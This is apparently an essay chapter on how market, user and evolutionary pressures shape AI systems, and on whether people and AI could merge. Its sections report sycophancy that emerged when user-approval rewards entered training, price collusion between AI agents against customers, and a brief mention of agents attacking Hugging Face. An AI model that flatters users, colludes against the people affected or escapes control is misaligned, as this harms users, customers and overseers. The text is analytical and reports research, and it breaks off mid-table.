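All this evidence concerns which AI products employers buy and how they use them. Employers' purchases are a selection pressure, but they do not show that AI systems are inheriting a greater tendency to work with people or without them. The same Claude model can be used in a chat where the user revises every paragraph and in an automated program that nobody watches, so employers can shift from one use to the other without any change in the model's weights.

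To show that buyers are selecting for collaboration as an inherited trait, researchers would have to compare models that differ in it, for example in how often they stop to consult a person. They would also need evidence that the more collaborative models won more business because of that difference, and that their successors kept the trait. Anthropic's index cannot provide this evidence because it covers only Claude and has no data on customers who chose a competitor.

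A company can also add or remove collaborative behaviour without retraining the model. It might add a rule to its coding product that the agent needs a person's permission to delete files, then drop the rule in the next update because customers found it annoying. If the model had never learned to ask for permission by itself, it would stop asking as soon as the rule was removed.

Over several generations, though, customers' choices could affect the models. If customers prefer agents that finish without asking questions, developers have a reason to train the next model to ask fewer. If courts and insurers require firms to check AI output, developers have a reason to train models that explain their work clearly. Qubit reports that much of the AI software the interviewed companies had bought from outside suppliers was overtaken by newer models within months. So selection among products can be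 very fast, but these customers switched to get more capable models, which may be easier or harder for people to work with.

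## What users and other AI systems reward

Employers mostly judge an AI system by its work, but people who ask a chatbot about their own lives often judge it by whether they like the answer. Developers use those users' judgements to train later versions, so a chatbot can gain a larger place in people's lives by pleasing them, even if its advice makes them worse off.

### How approval ratings enter training

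OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user approval affects the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and OpenAI scores the answers. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

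The balance between these signals can determine whether a model learns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total, even if no one at the company wants a flattering model.

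Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

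OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial that suggested users liked it. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to win approval, users will probably approve of it in a trial too.

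OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over such problems even when users like the model.

The withdrawal is evidence that a developer can select against a trait that users reward, at least when the trait is obvious and embarrassing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that users come to regret, but less with advice that leads a contented user to treat someone else badly, because the other person does not rate the answer.

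### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this flattery is and how it affects people. They first gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

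The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the forum had blamed the person they were playing. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns.

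Participants who received flattery rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In both the first experiment and the live chats, they rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. These percentages are changes in average ratings, so the 13% figure does not mean that 13% more people would come back.

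The imagined quarrels are better evidence than the real ones that flattery distorts judgement, because a large group of readers had already decided who was to blame. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some participants may have been right to feel confident. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so criticism making people more apologetic could explain part of the difference. All the results concern what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what they later did.

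Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement, so a warning label would probably do little to reduce that effect. A warm, human-like tone also made no significant difference to their judgement, which suggests that a developer could keep a chatbot friendly while training it to disagree.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, since users prefer it. OpenAI's withdrawal of its update is a limited counterexample, because users may never complain about ordinary levels of flattery. The flattering chatbot in the live experiment was at that ordinary level, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial models did.

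### How users brought GPT-4o back

Users later delayed the retirement of GPT-4o itself. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the events of August 2025 as they happened. The later dates come from an OpenAI announcement (2026), the help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and OpenAI's list of retired models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice |
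| 8 August 2025 | Chief executive Sam Altman promises to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o is available again to all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except in custom versions for businesses and universities |
| 3 April 2026 | Those custom versions lose it too |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the main versions still available to software developers |

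Some users who objected had built their working routines around GPT-4o. Others were attached to it. One wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that it had helped with anxiety and depression. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and no longer made it the default. If the share applied to the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in August 2025, it would be about 700,000 people.

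The campaign also affected later models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its successors kept some of what users had liked about it. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

### Mutualism, exploitation or product demand

VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that some researchers saw a kind of self-preservation in these events. They argued that training had made GPT-4o so gratifying that people used it more, grew loyal to it and campaigned to keep it. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and considered the campaign part of the problem.

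Ordinary product demand explains most of what happened. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985, customers protested and the company brought the old drink back within three months. Customer demand can bring back a product that does nothing to preserve itself. OpenAI likewise had paying customers who wanted an older product, and it retired that product once few of them were using it.

Unlike a soft drink, GPT-4o could adjust what it said to each person, and OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, so some of the demand came from the training. This means a model can exploit users without intending to, whether or not selection for engagement counts as domestication.

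This was mutualism if users gained as well as the model. The model gained about six months of further use in ChatGPT. A user who wrote better stories with it than with GPT-5 also gained, but one who preferred it because it never questioned a delusion probably lost. Both kinds of user would have asked for the model back, so the protests are not evidence of which kind was more common.

A longer experiment could help settle this. Researchers could randomly assign people either a warm chatbot that flatters or an equally warm one that disagrees when it should, then compare their lives after several months. They would also need to ask the participants' friends and relatives, who may bear much of the harm.

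### When AI systems choose between sellers

People increasingly let AI systems choose products and screen applications for them, so these systems do some of the selecting too. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer items described by a language model. On average, the models chose such items more often than people did.

An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (2024), gives detailed figures for two of its tests. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products and 100 scientific papers. They showed a model two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by AI, and asked which item it recommended. Research assistants did a similar task without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often GPT-4 and the assistants chose the item with the AI-written description.

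| AI-written text | GPT-4's choices | People's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 87–88% | 28% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 55–62% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 77% | 60% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 46% |

The product results are the stronger evidence of bias, because people mostly preferred the human-written advertisements. They should have liked the AI-written ones too if those were simply better. People did like GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may have written good ones. The gap between AI and human preferences for those abstracts is also smaller than it looks, because the human assistants could say that they had no preference. Excluding those answers, they chose GPT-4's abstracts 65% of the time.

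The human baseline is weak, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from a few research assistants and not from real shoppers. Position bias may also hide some of the models' preference for AI-written text. GPT-4 chose the first product about 75% of the time, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. If a model picks the first item in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the AI-written item in 90% of the rest, its measured preference for AI-written items is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%.

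The models do not seem to have favoured their own relatives. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions about 90% of the time but its own only 70–74% of the time, and models from other companies also strongly preferred GPT-4's text. A shared preference for certain prose styles would explain this better than the kin selection that Hendrycks expects. In other settings, a model can still favour its own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines this bias in recruitment, where applicants and employers may both use language models.

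Even a moderate preference matters if a seller has to pass several AI systems. Suppose three automated buyers in a row each compare a human-written offer with an equally good AI-written one, and each picks the AI-written offer 60% of the time. The AI-written offer gets through all three about 22% of the time (0.6³), and the human-written one about 6% of the time (0.4³).

People can avoid this disadvantage by having AI write their offers. Laurito and colleagues expect the bias to favour both AI agents and people who use AI, so it would disadvantage only people who do not use it. Such a bias would push sellers to depend on AI, which is one form of integration. A carpenter who pays for a chatbot to describe her tables may sell no more than before once every other carpenter does the same, but she would risk losing sales if she stopped paying.

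### Cooperation among language-model agents

AI agents can also reward each other for cooperating. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation would evolve in groups of 12 agents playing the donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents are donors and decide how much to give a partner, who receives double that amount. The same two agents are never paired again, so a donor cannot expect its partner to give anything back.

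Everyone finishes with 10 units if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything it has, because the gifts keep doubling. Yet each donor does better in the short run by keeping its units and receiving from others.

Indirect reciprocity can solve this problem if donors help only those with a good record of giving. In a standard model, freeloaders then cannot take over if

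q × b > c,

where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. Here the benefit is twice the cost, so donors must know the record more than half the time. Agents that give to everybody can still undermine the system, because they also feed the freeloaders. Lasting cooperation requires agents to withhold help from freeloaders without damaging their own reputations.

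In the experiment, donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After each game, the richest half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations. The model's weights never changed, so the agents inherited only written strategies.

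Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. In a second version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Encounters with punishment | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grew in three of five runs | 0.06% | Agents became richer |
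| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Grew slightly, then collapsed in several runs | 14.29% | Agents became much poorer |
| GPT-4o | Declined in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

Small differences at the start may have mattered a great deal. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where it failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the idea that cooperation needs enough generous agents to get going.

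All three models are from 2024, and another game or prompt could change their order, so the results do not rank current models. Every group also consisted of copies of a single model, whereas agents from many companies will meet in real markets. Still, the results are evidence against any general claim that language models will learn to cooperate with each other. GPT-4o, which many users found warm, was the worst of the three at cooperating with copies of itself, so pleasing people and cooperating with other AI systems may be separate traits.

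### Cooperation that leaves people out

The donor game has no human players, so even perfect cooperation in it would not be evidence of how the agents treat people. Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation between agents can be harmful, for example when agents for competing firms collude on prices.

Suppose two shops let AI agents set the price of a product that costs them £8. If the agents compete, they charge £9, and each shop sells 50 a day for a profit of £50. If they cooperate and charge £12, each shop sells only 40 a day but makes £160. By the standards of the donor game, agents that cooperate like this are a success. Both shops would want to keep them and run more copies, while customers would pay a third more or go without.

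Agents have also worked together against outsiders in practice, as METR reported of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Indirect reciprocity among AI agents could still protect people, but only if agents knew how their partners treated people. Agents that see only dealings between agents cannot penalise one that cheats its customers. The donor game gives some idea of how much information matters. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step back instead of three, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents, and the Gemini agents' small gains disappeared.

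Better records would not be enough if agents had no reason to act on them. A supplier's agent, for example, would have little reason to avoid a shop known to cheat only people. The pressure would then have to come from customers, courts or the supplier's owners, who could drop agents that do business with such shops.

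## Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

People and AI systems can exploit or abandon each other as long as each can reproduce without the other. If they could reproduce only together, an AI system that ruined its human partner would lose its own chance of having successors. In what biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit, and selection then acts on the unit as a whole. Some biologists think that people and AI could form such a unit, a human-AI composite.

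### How separate organisms became one

The complex cells that make up animals and plants descend from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. Their relationship was probably loose at first and may have been hostile, according to Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). Over time, the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria inside the cell. Now neither partner can reproduce alone, and a mitochondrion that kills its cell dies with it.

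Multicellular life began when the descendants of a single cell stayed together. Almost all the cells in a human body leave no descendants after the person dies. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only because eggs and sperm carry the same genes, so a liver cell that serves the body well helps its own genes spread.

Biologists call the origin of multicellular life a fraternal transition because the cells that joined together were related. They call the origin of complex cells an egalitarian transition because it joined unrelated partners. "Egalitarian" describes how the partners start out, but they can end up very unequal.

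According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, once a transition is complete, the parts can replicate only within the whole, and selection no longer acts on them individually. This is slightly too strong, since a transition reduces conflict between the parts without ending it. Cancer cells, for example, still multiply at the expense of the body they belong to.

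### How a group can start to reproduce

It is hard to explain how groups begin to reproduce, because selection among groups could improve the way they reproduce but can't start until they do. The biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a group's surroundings can supply the means of reproduction it lacks, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

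He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from. The mats therefore vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, even though the bacteria have no built-in way of reproducing as groups. Cells that grow fast and sink their mat early tend to lose out to slower cells that build lasting mats.

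Rainey also reports an experiment with two versions of one bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. The researchers filled 60 wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and started two new wells from each remaining one, using about 100 cells for each. Green cells grew faster, so when the researchers chose which wells to keep at random, every community was green after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, yellow communities survived.

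Selection on communities can therefore overcome an advantage that one partner has inside them, but in this experiment it worked only because the researchers kept selecting. Rainey expects that the cells would eventually evolve ways to maintain an even mixture on their own. For example, if only one in ten new communities matched its parent's colour, a mutation that made red cells interact more with green ones could raise that to half. Communities with the mutation would then have five times as many offspring of the right colour and would soon take over. In mathematical models, such interactions evolve and communities go on resembling their parents after the outside selection stops, but the experiment did not show this.

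### An assistant that children inherit

Rainey thinks that law or custom could do for people and AI what the reeds do for bacteria. His proposal works like this:

1. Everyone carries a device with an AI system that learns from its owner and influences the owner's health, decisions and relationships.
2. Some of this influence affects how many children people have.
3. A rule requires parents to copy the contents of their own device to a new one for each child.
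4. Children then inherit an AI system as well as genes, so combinations of person and AI that leave more children become more common.
5. Over many generations, selection makes people and their AI systems more dependent on each other, until the combination persists without the rule.

Engineers would not need to put anything into human genes. Parents already take a small step in this direction when they hand down an old phone with its apps and subscriptions still on it. The second step is also partly realistic, since *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the choice of partners, careers and access to education among the things AI already influences. The AI system would depend on its owner from the start, but the owner could at first manage without it.

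Rainey suspects that inheriting algorithms from only one parent would work best, as with mitochondria. If a child's device received algorithms from both parents, an algorithm that was good at displacing the others could spread even if it harmed the child. He also worries about who would control the copying. A government or religious group could add algorithms that steer families towards its own goals, and children would inherit those too.

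One objection is that people have always passed tools to their children, and a good hammer can also help its owner survive. Rainey accepts that hammers and people could in principle form a composite in the same way. But a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas an AI system learns from its owner and can change the owner's behaviour at once. This is a reason to expect dependence on AI to grow faster, but it does not make the rule about copying any easier to introduce or keep.

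### When a lineage's own product becomes part of it

Unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, AI was made by people. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces something that later becomes an inherited part of a new individual. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition, because the new part would look like an ordinary tool for a long time.

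Most products of a lineage never create a new kind of individual. When a cell accidentally makes an extra copy of a gene, the copy can gain a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Language and farming tools greatly changed the conditions in which people evolved, but they didn't create a new kind of individual either.

Transmissible cancers show that a lineage's own product can become its parasite. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, living tumour cells pass from one animal to another and keep growing. These cells descend from the body cells of an animal that may have died long ago, and they now evolve by natural selection as a separate population. The closest parallel in AI would be a system that copied itself without permission and ran on stolen computing power.

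A parasite of this sort can also become part of a larger whole. Rainey cites experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited their group became the cells that started new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. The outcome depended on ecological conditions, which again provided some of the structure the cells lacked.

Rainey describes three ways AI and people might evolve together. First, companies might run and keep updating large systems that everybody uses. These systems could change which people have the most children, but a person and an AI would not reproduce as a unit. Second, AI systems might copy themselves, evolve as independent populations and then form partnerships with people. Third, children might inherit AI systems from their parents, as in his earlier proposal.

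Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description of centrally updated systems, the one case in which no composite reproduces. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that he is setting out the conditions for a transition, not predicting one.

### Three candidates

To be units of selection, human-AI composites would have to differ, reproduce and pass on their traits, as any other unit must. They would not need to have a single mind each. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats whether they do as a further question. The table applies the three conditions to three possible composites.

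| Candidate | What varies | What reproduces | What offspring inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a lifelong assistant | People, and what their assistants have learned | The person; the assistant only if someone copies it | Genes, and the assistant's contents if parents pass them on |
| Firm run largely by AI | Software, routines and staff | Usually nothing today, but founders could copy the AI system into new firms | Software and routines, but not staff |
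| Whole society | Laws, customs and technology | Very little, since societies mostly grow, split or absorb each other | Culture, much of which also spreads between societies |

If people had lifelong AI assistants and passed them on to their children, central updates would weaken the inheritance of the assistants' habits. Suppose parents give a newborn an assistant with unusual habits, and each yearly update removes half of the remaining difference between it and the standard version. By the time the child is 20, about a millionth of the original difference remains. If each update removed only a tenth, about 12% would remain, which might be enough for selection to act on.

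Human generations are also long. Suppose 1% of families have a type of assistant that gives them 5% more children per generation than other families. Those families would take about 94 generations, or 2,350 years, to make up half the population. The copying rule would have to last for much of that time, and few laws have lasted so long. By Lo and Zhao's estimate, AI would go through thousands of generations in that time.

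A good assistant could spread much faster if people copied it from their neighbours, but its success would then no longer depend on its owner's. Rainey's rule makes parents copy the assistant for their children but does not stop a company from selling it to a million strangers. The assistant could then spread widely even if its first owner had no children, which a mitochondrion cannot do because it has no such way to leave its cell. To keep the assistant's success tied to its owner's, lawmakers would have to ban most other copying, which companies and customers would probably resist.

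Scientific American predicts that AI will enter existing institutions gradually, and describes a hypothetical company with a human owner in which machines handle operations and research. Ordinary firms vary and compete, but they seldom reproduce. A chain that opens another shop has usually grown rather than reproduced, because head office still controls the shop and its money.

Rainey thinks AI could change this. Suppose a delivery company stores its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. Ten entrepreneurs each buy a copy and hire local staff, and their firms resemble the original. If the most successful firms then sell copies to other entrepreneurs, competition starts to select among families of firms. With a new generation every year, a type with a 5% advantage per generation could go from 1% to half of all such firms in 94 years, compared with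 2,350 years if each generation took 25 years.

The firm is therefore the most plausible candidate, but not a very reassuring one. The AI system would pass from firm to firm, while each new firm would hire its people afresh, much as a young soybean plant picks up bacteria from the soil. A firm could have many offspring even if its staff were miserable. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI system's routines. A firm that no longer needed staff could keep reproducing without them.

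The owner would be in a stronger position, at least at first. Scientific American predicts that owners will profit from their control of AI while people without it become unemployed and poor. People also have a desire to dominate others, which may be a large part of what they contribute to a hybrid firm. This answers the argument that AI systems are safe because they lack that desire.

Some scholars call human society a superorganism, meaning that its members are becoming like cells in a body. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) tested this idea by tracking three features that also increased during the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect colonies. Over 12,000 years, the largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had two to four occupations, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, and a current American list has 5,412.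 It also became almost impossible for a small group to survive outside society, because no small group has all the necessary skills.

Carmel suggests that human society is going through a transition but is still at an "embryonic" stage, since states often collapse. Two differences from biology count against the idea. No human society has a separate class that does all the reproducing, as a queen bee does for her hive. People can also belong to a country, a church and a multinational firm at the same time, whereas a cell belongs to one body.

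Carmel's three features measure complexity, and a society can become more complex without leaving any offspring. Rainey compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, where the populations compete but neither reproduces as a unit. He thinks that for societies to reproduce as hives do, rulers would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or to have children outside the group, and split the groups that did well. People would constantly gain by breaking these rules, so he considers this kind of transition very unlikely.

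Carmel answers that a cultural transition does not need differential reproduction, because people can change a society just by behaving differently. This may be true, but it removes the main reason to expect selection to align the interests of people and AI. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions without producing new evolutionary individuals. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call the field still largely speculative in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to a journal issue containing Carmel's and Rainey's papers. They ended the issue with an article by Daniel McShea, who gives four reasons to doubt that any such human transition has happened or will happen soon.

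AI could make a society more like an organism without making it reproduce. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a global AI system that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them, but does not replicate. If people and this system formed a single worldwide unit, it would have no rivals. Selection needs a population of competing units, so it could not favour global units that treated people well over ones that treated them badly.

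### What would happen to the people

Hochberg thinks the prospect is not necessarily threatening. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he points out that many of life's great transitions led to more complex and stable organisation despite a loss of autonomy. But the new whole became more stable, not necessarily its individual parts. Worker bees, for example, mostly give up reproduction, and many cells in a developing body die so that it takes the right shape.

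In the composite that Rainey and Hochberg describe, AI would coordinate memory, behaviour and decisions, while people would provide bodies, energy and reproduction. Complex cells have a similar division of labour between the nucleus and the mitochondria. In a 2026 paper, Rainey warns that people, like mitochondria, could end up with an essential role but little control. Inventing AI would not protect them, because selection would favour whichever arrangement left the most offspring.

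People might still gain something in return. Carmel observes that states have increased their control over citizens while protecting them better from murder, famine and war. A composite might likewise keep its people safe and healthy while leaving them few decisions to make. Mutual dependence would also give the AI part a strong reason not to let people die out, as long as it had no substitute for them.

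But in Rainey's scheme, selection on composites of people and AI would reward having more children, whether or not the people were happier. An assistant that persuaded its owners to have six children they did not want would spread faster than one that helped its owners live well with one child. People who value freedom or small families could therefore lose out even if the transition went exactly as the theory describes.

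AI might also evolve without merging with humans. The institute's account of Rainey and Hochberg's work mentions the danger that AI could begin to evolve by Darwinian principles and become uncontrollable. Szathmáry, who developed the theory of major transitions with John Maynard Smith in the 1990s, warns of the same danger in his work with Müller and Steels.

### The argument that only merger is stable

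Some advocates of merger argue that the only lasting option for people is a partnership with AI in which neither side can function without the other. In their view, open conflict would end when one side won. People could keep AI systems as obedient tools, but competitors who gave their systems more freedom would pull ahead. People could isolate AI systems and use them only as advisers, but isolation would do little to limit their influence if everyone followed the advice. If AI systems governed, people would have no bargaining power and perhaps eventually no place in society.

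This does not show that all the alternatives are unstable. Government by AI could last indefinitely. The objection to it is that people would lose their say, which is a good reason to avoid it but does not show that it cannot happen. The objections to obedient tools and isolated advisers are based on a pressure whose strength has not been measured. Drug companies also face pressure to skip expensive trials, yet regulators have made them run trials for decades.

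Competition would also threaten a partnership between humans and AI. To keep AI dependent on people, advocates of the partnership suggest that no AI system should be able to move money or control infrastructure without approval from several systems under human supervision. If competition would lead firms to free their AI tools from human control, it would also lead them to drop these approvals. Governments might prevent that with strict laws, but laws strong enough to preserve a partnership may also be able to keep AI systems as tools.

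Biology does not support the claim that only mergers last, either. Bees and flowering plants, for example, have had a long partnership without a merger. Scientific American points out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved. Some live much as they did before, while others found new opportunities, such as living in the guts of animals. Mitochondria may also make mergers look safer than they are, because mergers that failed early would have left few traces.

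In a more cautious version of the argument, a far more capable AI would displace people in a loose partnership, but merger would prevent this by making them part of the stronger agent. That could work while the agent needed its human part and could not replace it. But a competitor could design an AI system that needed no human part, and merger would be stable only if merged agents could compete with such systems. The analogy with cells offers little guidance here, because a nucleus cannot design a substitute for its mitochondria, whereas many engineers are already trying to build AI systems that can do everything people do at work.

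## How the category of the human could widen

If people merged with AI systems, others might disagree about whether the result was still human. The answer affects any claim about integration, because integration means lasting involvement with people and so depends on who counts as a person. There are at least four criteria for counting as human, or as "one of us". By biological descent, everyone with human parents counts. On the extended mind view, the tools a person thinks with count as part of that person. By membership, anything that a legal system or community treats as a person counts. By cultural descent, anything that inherits human knowledge and values counts.

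These criteria often give different results. A newborn baby is human by descent but has almost no culture yet. A company is a legal person, and a language model has learned from more human writing than anyone could read, but neither is descended from humans.

### Descent and a boundary that has moved

If descent determines who is human, babies and people with severe dementia are included whatever their abilities, and AI systems are excluded however well they behave. Rainey imagines a child who inherits an AI assistant from her parents. Only the child would be human by this criterion.

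Even descent does not sharply define who is human. In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, the archaeologist Högberg (2026) notes that *Homo sapiens* interbred with Neanderthals and Denisovans some 45,000 to 65,000 years ago. He also argues that technology is part of what makes people human. On this view, humans were never purely biological, even before AI. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, far older than our species, and people cannot survive without tools. A blind man who explores a street with his stick perceives the ground at the stick's tip, almost as if the stick were part of his arm.

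Two well-known humanities texts reach a similar conclusion. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), the feminist theorist Donna Haraway argued that the boundaries between human and animal, and between organism and machine, had already broken down. She called people cyborgs, or hybrids of organism and machine. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued that the self-contained individual, who owns himself and acts by his own free will, is a historical idea, not a fixed fact about human beings. But Hayles did not think people could leave their bodies behind. She objected strongly to the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea of transferring a mind to a computer, because it treats thought as information that needs no particular body.

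The boundary of a category can still matter if it moves, just as countries disagree about when a child becomes an adult but all need an age at which people can sign contracts. The history of tools gives good reason to doubt that using AI could make someone less human. It gives much less reason to count the AI itself as human, since people have depended on axes for millions of years without considering them human.

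### Minds that extend into tools

Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that part of a person's mind can lie outside the body. They proposed that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, instead of rotating it in their imagination. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000.

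Their best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. They list four features of his case:

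- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds automatically.
- He wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it earlier.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They also think that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs in the same way.

The main objection is that supporting a thought is different from being part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. They point out that a nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. They want a "mark of the cognitive", something that distinguishes thinking from other processes, and suggest that thoughts must involve meanings that do not come from social convention.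 The words in Otto's notebook would fail this test because their meanings come only from agreement among English speakers. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their mark is only a proposal.

Constant use does not make a tool part of the mind, as the objection says, but Clark and Chalmers also argue that the notebook does the same job as memory. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reject the charge of fallacy too, but add the condition that the whole system must take responsibility for what it means.

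One of Adams and Aizawa's supporting arguments is weaker now than when they made it. They wrote that brains process information differently from consumer electronics, which is why brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars while the devices could not. AI systems can now do all three. They may still work on different principles from the brain, but examples of what machines cannot do are no longer good evidence of that difference.

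### Thinking with generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature, and that recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that help people decide which mental work to hand over. For example, a researcher might let a chatbot find a reference but not decide which questions matter.

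A chatbot fits the notebook criteria less well than it seems to. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it. Someone who trusts a chatbot just as automatically will accept its mistakes, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies this as the main way human-AI teams fail. It concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not extending their mind into it. Because the original criteria require automatic trust, careless users would have the most extended minds. The paper treats Hernández-Orallo and Vold's looser idea of "AI extenders", which does not require such trust, as a better fit. Users of extenders may still lose the skill that the AI replaces, or the AI may manipulate them.

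A writer may accept a chatbot's ending to her sentence and only then decide that it is what she meant. She did not quite intend the ending beforehand, but the chatbot did more than store it for her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call such hybrid creation "midtended".

Shi avoids a yes-or-no answer by distinguishing five levels of integration between a person and an AI system.

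| Level | How to recognise it | Status |
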